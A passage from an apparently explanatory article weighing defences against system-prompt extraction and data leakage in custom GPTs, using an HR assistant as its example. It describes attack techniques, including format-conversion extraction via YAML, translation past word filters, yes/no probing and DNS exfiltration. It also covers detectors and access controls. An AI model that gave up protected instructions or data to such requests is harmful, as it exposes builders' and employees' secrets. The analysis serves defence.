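The table shows results for 30 realistic system prompts and 59 attack messages from the Raccoon collection, none of which the search had used. Each figure is the average share of prompts whose meaning a message recovered, as judged by another model.

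| Protection | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| A decoy instruction in front of the real ones | 39% | 41% | 32% |
| One sentence forbidding disclosure | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Optimised shield | 8% | 5% | 4% |

The shield did far better than the single sentence, but an attacker needs only one message that works. An average of 8% could mean that 8% of the prompts leak to every message and the rest leak to none. It could also mean that each message has an independent 8% chance of working on any prompt, in which case an attacker who sends all 59 succeeds $1 - 0.92^{59} \approx 99\%$ of the time. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Nobody in the test wrote new attacks after seeing how the shielded assistants responded, and Jawad and Brunel warn that a shield may not work against kinds of attack missing from its search.

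The shielded assistants scored between 99.7% and 114.8% of their earlier quality, which suggests almost no loss of usefulness, but the scores could be this high even if most answers got modestly worse. A score of 114.8% is a strange result for adding a security notice. The score is an average of ratios, one per question, each dividing the shielded answer's similarity to a reference answer by the original answer's similarity. If nine answers lose 10% of their similarity and one that was poor before triples its similarity, the average is 111%.

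Another weakness is that models may disclose their instructions when the request looks like a formatting job. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets such as access keys, and kept the 46 whose secrets no model disclosed when asked directly. They then asked for the instructions in various formats. Ciphers and codes such as Morse seldom worked, but common structured programming formats such as YAML, which is used for settings files, worked very well. The models apparently processed these requests as conversions of existing text rather than as disclosure.

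As a defence, a reasoning model rewrote each prompt once, without seeing the attacks. It turned a loose request for confidentiality into numbered rules: reveal no part of the secret, don't acknowledge that it exists, refuse any request that would lead to disclosure, and put these rules above all others.

| Model | Leaked as YAML, before | After rewriting | Leaked in at least one of three structured formats, before | After rewriting |
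|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 63% | 98% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% | 35% | 96% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 54% | 96% | 76% |

The paper calls the figures in the last two columns averages, but they are higher than the rate for any single format, so they must count a prompt as leaked if any of the three formats worked. That count is more useful than an average because an attacker can try all three. Rewriting helped a lot on Gemini but little on Llama. The attackers didn't adapt here either, using one fixed sentence and changing only the name of the format, although Sahu and colleagues noticed that adding a single word could change the result substantially.

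The tests didn't measure how much less useful the defences made the assistants, and the loss could be considerable for one like HR's. Its job is to explain rules, so a broad ban on discussing its own rules might make it refuse a question about the rules on sick pay. A ban on acknowledging the secret would also clash with HR's instruction to refer questions about the Leeds closure to a named manager.

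No wording can hide a rule that shows in the assistant's behaviour. Suppose an employee asks whether the Leeds office will close and is referred to a manager, then asks about Bristol and is told that the documents don't mention it. Even without seeing HR's page, she can infer that it has a rule about Leeds. HR could prevent this by having the assistant refer questions about the future of any office to the same manager.

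### Filters on answers

An output filter is a program that checks each answer before the user sees it. A simple version blocks any answer that shares five consecutive words with the system prompt. The filter is ordinary software, so nothing the model writes can change this rule.

The filter compares words and not meaning. An answer saying that staff mustn't learn about the March closure of Leeds gives away HR's secret, but shares no five-word sequence with HR's sentence about it. In Jawad and Brunel's tests on GPT-4.1 mini, the filter cut leakage from 59% to 3% with the standard messages, but only from 59% to 48% when the same messages asked for the answer in another language. Their shield held leakage to 5% and 6% in the same two tests. Even with the standard messages, the filter only cut leakage from 42% to 18% on GPT-5 mini, probably because that model tends to paraphrase. Only 2% of its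 answers were close to word-for-word copies.

Slow leakage is even harder for such a filter to detect, because no single answer contains anything to match. If the model answers yes-or-no questions about the date, four are enough to identify the month of the closure, since $2^4 = 16$ is more than 12.

The filter also blocks harmless answers. If the instructions on HR's page include recommending that people "contact the HR service desk", the filter will block every answer containing that phrase. HR could exempt such phrases, but would have to keep the list of exemptions up to date.

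### Detecting a series of probing questions

Some systems check the user's messages instead. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector that analyses a whole session because an attacker who rewords the same request many times leaves a pattern.

A small model first scores each message on its own and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then turns the remaining messages into embeddings and links each one to the most similar earlier message, provided that the similarity is above a threshold. The linked messages form groups, and each group $C$ gets a score that adds up the similarities $w_{ij}$ of its links:

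$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij}$$

Thirty messages joined by 29 links, each with a similarity of 0.8, score 23.2, while unrelated questions score zero. An employee who revises one letter thirty times will also get a high score. A neural network therefore checks whether the shape of each unusually high-scoring group looks like an attack. If it does, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

In tests that mixed four kinds of attack with ordinary requests, AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. When the harmless messages came from ordinary conversations of several turns, it caught every attack message and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless ones. It took about 33 milliseconds per message, too short a delay for users to notice.

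When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even at a rate of a few per cent. If HR's assistant gets 2,000 messages a week and ten of them are attacks, those rates would produce between 27 and 68 false alarms. An employee who asks about leave too persistently may trigger one and lose her session. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but some of these don't fit its other figures. In one test, AdvGuard caught 99.95% of attacks with 3.4% false alarms. With the stated mix of one attack message to nine harmless ones, that gives an F1 score of about 87%, but the paper reports 98%.

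Nayan and colleagues also put AdvGuard between two automated attackers and their targets, so that the attackers received its refusals and could respond to them. The attackers were PLeak, the optimised-message attack from 2024, and LeakAgent, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of cases in which the whole system prompt appeared in the output of Qwen 2.5, the target that leaked the most without protection.

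| Defence | What it has to see or control | PLeak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | 98% |
| Protective text before and after the user's message | The text sent to the model | 91% | 95% |
| Filter for leaked text | The answer and the secret prompt | 29% | 33% |
| Prompt rewritten into an obscure equivalent | The prompt's representation | 1% | 14% |
| PromptKeeper, which regenerates suspicious answers without the real prompt | Answers, their probabilities and the generation step | 1% | 3% |
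| AdvGuard | The user's messages | 2% | 9% |

This is a better test than a fixed list, but the attackers adapted only to the replies. Neither tried to fool AdvGuard, for instance by sending messages that were as dissimilar as possible. PLeak also does most of its searching on a practice model, so it could learn little from refusals. Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading an attack over many accounts or wordings would make it slow and expensive, which may be true, but they didn't test it.

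A patient attacker might not need to hide, because AdvGuard analyses a group only once it has 30 messages. Before that, it relies on the score for each message, which on its own caught 69% of the attack messages in the tests on conversations. The agent in *Just Ask* never needed more than 20 attempts per model to succeed by that paper's definition. AdvGuard also doesn't check instructions that arrive in a document or web page.

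HR couldn't install filters or detectors in a custom GPT, because OpenAI runs all the software between the employee and the model. They are options for platforms and for companies that build their own chat software.

### What training adds

Training a model to prioritise the system prompt over the user's message makes the prompt harder to extract, but only if the prompt forbids disclosure. If an HR assistant's system prompt contains no such rule, a request for its instructions doesn't conflict with it, and even a model that always prioritises the system prompt could comply. The training and the rule against disclosure therefore depend on each other.

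The best evidence comes from OpenAI's contest with paid human attackers, who could adapt as they liked. The tasks tested several kinds of rule, not just keeping secrets. The extra training reduced the success rate per attempt from 1.5% to about 0.25%. The lower figure is an estimate based on the 12% of tasks that attackers still broke, and it assumes that attempts were independent. The training also led to slightly worse ratings in ordinary chat.

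### A salary file in a shared store

Suppose HR adds a spreadsheet of all 400 salaries to the documents its assistant can search, because managers need it for budgeting, and writes in the instructions that the assistant must not reveal salaries to other staff. Twenty curious employees then make ten attempts each. With the success rates from OpenAI's contest, the chance that at least one of the 200 attempts works is

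$$1 - 0.985^{200} \approx 95\%$$

before the extra training and $1 - 0.9975^{200} \approx 39\%$ after it. The contest's tasks weren't about salary files and real attempts aren't independent, so these are rough figures. Still, the chance of a leak grows with every attempt, and better training only slows the growth.

The alternative is a search that checks the employee's access rights first. For a question $q$ from a user $u$, it returns the best matches from the set

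$$\{\, c \in \mathcal{D} : u \in A(c) \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the store and $A(c)$ is the list of people who may open the file that chunk $c$ comes from. If the employee isn't on the list for the salary file, its chunks never enter the context window. The model can't reveal them however cleverly she asks, and 200 attempts are no more dangerous than one.

The software has to check permissions before it ranks the search results. If it picks the ten best matches first and then removes the forbidden ones, a question about a colleague's pay might return two results instead of ten, which reveals to the employee that relevant files exist. She also gets worse answers to legitimate questions, because forbidden chunks take places that permitted ones could have filled.

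This defence fails if the lists are wrong. If someone has pasted the salary table into meeting minutes that all staff can open, the search will follow the lists and show it to any of them. Maintaining the lists takes work, and an assistant that is good at finding things makes old mistakes in them easier to exploit. Access rights also don't prevent a leak when a manager is allowed to see the file and a planted instruction makes her assistant send it elsewhere.

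A custom GPT's knowledge files have no per-user access list, so HR would need a separate GPT for managers. With a connected app, access depends on whose account the connection uses. OpenAI says a plugin can't reach content outside the permissions of its app connection, but some apps use a connection that an administrator set up for the workspace. If HR's connection used an account that could open the salary file, the permission check would apply to that account, not to the employee asking.

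HR can test access control far more conclusively than it can test a refusal rule. It can put an invented name with an odd salary into the file, sign in as an ordinary employee and search for the name. If any result contains the name, the control doesn't work. Repeating the test with a few accounts of each kind covers most of the ways the access lists could be wrong.

### Removing what an attacker could use

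Access keys and passwords don't belong in a prompt. The program that contacts the outside service can keep the key and add it after the model has written its request, so the model never reads the key. OpenAI similarly tells people who host websites with ChatGPT to save keys as secret settings and keep them out of chats and site content. If the prompts in Sahu and colleagues' test had been built this way, they would have contained no keys to leak. An attacker might still trick the assistant into using the service, so the key should allow only what the task requires.

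Turning off the code sandbox had a large effect on file theft in 2024. Researchers could download original files from nearly all the GPTs they tested with the sandbox on and from none with it off. They compared different GPTs rather than testing the same ones both ways, but the copying method needs a sandbox to work. Turning off the sandbox didn't stop file text from reaching the browser in other ways. It would also leave HR's assistant unable to count exactly how many people have more than ten days of leave left.

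Limiting outside connections can stop an attack at its last step, when data has to leave. If HR's assistant can contact only the leave-booking system, a planted instruction to send the conversation to another server fails even if the model follows it. This works only if the limits cover every way data can leave. ChatGPT's sandbox was supposed to have no internet access, but researchers still got data out through DNS lookups. In Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI by default disables uploading plugins and creating plugins that connect to outside tool servers, so staff can't add a useful connection without asking an administrator.

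The evidence for these measures comes mostly from reasoning about how they work, rather than from experiments with attackers who adapted to them. This gap isn't serious for access control and keys, because their protection doesn't depend on how the model responds to wording. To get past them, an attacker would have to find a bug or a wrong setting, and security testers have long experience of looking for both.

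### Whether the prompt should be a secret

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It advises builders not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. The best argument for this advice is that a builder can't tell whether someone has extracted the prompt, and the measurements suggest that a persistent attacker usually gets at least part of it. A system whose safety depends on nobody knowing the prompt may therefore already be unsafe. If a system would stay safe with its prompt published, a leak hardly matters. Publishing the prompt also lets users check whether the instructions work against them, as those of the health disinformation assistants did.

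Many builders, and the researchers who design these defences, treat the prompt as valuable property. Jawad and Brunel call it the core intellectual property of many commercial products, and point out that people buy and sell good prompts in online marketplaces. On this view, even imperfect secrecy is worth having, because a defence that costs nothing to run and stops casual copiers can protect months of work for long enough to matter. Leaked instructions can also help an attacker plan the next attack. And if a builder sues a copier, as OpenEvidence did, a court will ask what the builder did to keep the prompt secret.

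OWASP's argument is about security and the builders' is mostly about commercial value, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. A builder can add a shield to slow down copiers and still make sure that no password, access rule or confidential fact depends on it. But competitors can often imitate an assistant from its ordinary answers, so guarding the exact text protects less of the assistant's value than builders may think.

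The commercial argument doesn't apply to HR, because nobody wants to sell its page of instructions. The only damaging part is the sentence about Leeds. If HR replaced that sentence with a general rule to refer all questions about office locations to the named manager, employees could read the whole page without learning about the closure.

### Plugins as ZIP files

According to enlinea.pe, existing users of a custom GPT don't automatically get access to the plugin that replaces it, so whoever makes the switch has to share the plugin with them. If it is shared as a ZIP file, recipients upload the file to their own ChatGPT.

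Anyone who receives a migrated GPT as a plugin ZIP can almost certainly read its instructions. OpenAI's *Plugins*, a guide for developers, lists what the package contains: a small file that describes the plugin, settings for any tool server, and a folder for each skill, with its instructions in a text file called SKILL.md. Anyone who unpacks the ZIP can open that file and any reference files in the package. The layout has no encryption step, which a migrated GPT would need to keep its text from recipients. OpenAI doesn't say outright that recipients can read the text, so a builder should unpack her own ZIP and check its contents before she sends it.

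When a builder shared a custom GPT by public link or through the store, OpenAI let users chat with it but not view its settings. Anyone who wanted its instructions had to extract them through the model or find a flaw in the website. Recipients of a plugin in a ZIP file can read the instructions directly, so no defence that works on messages or answers protects them. If the builder also puts HR's disciplinary guide in the plugin, each recipient gets the whole guide.

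HR also loses control of the copy. If HR corrects its own version, anyone who uploaded the ZIP elsewhere keeps the old one until they upload a new one. A recipient could also edit the instructions and pass the package on as HR's. Inside a company workspace, HR can share the plugin without sending a file, and sharing it doesn't give colleagues the right to edit it. It's less clear whether they can read the skill's text that way, but HR can find out by asking one of them to try.

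OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* explains that a plugin can contain skills, a connection to a server that provides tools, or both. If the builder keeps her documents and valuable logic on her own server, the ZIP contains only the server's address and connection settings, and the server can verify a user's identity before returning anything. Setting up such a server requires programming skill, which many people who built custom GPTs don't have.
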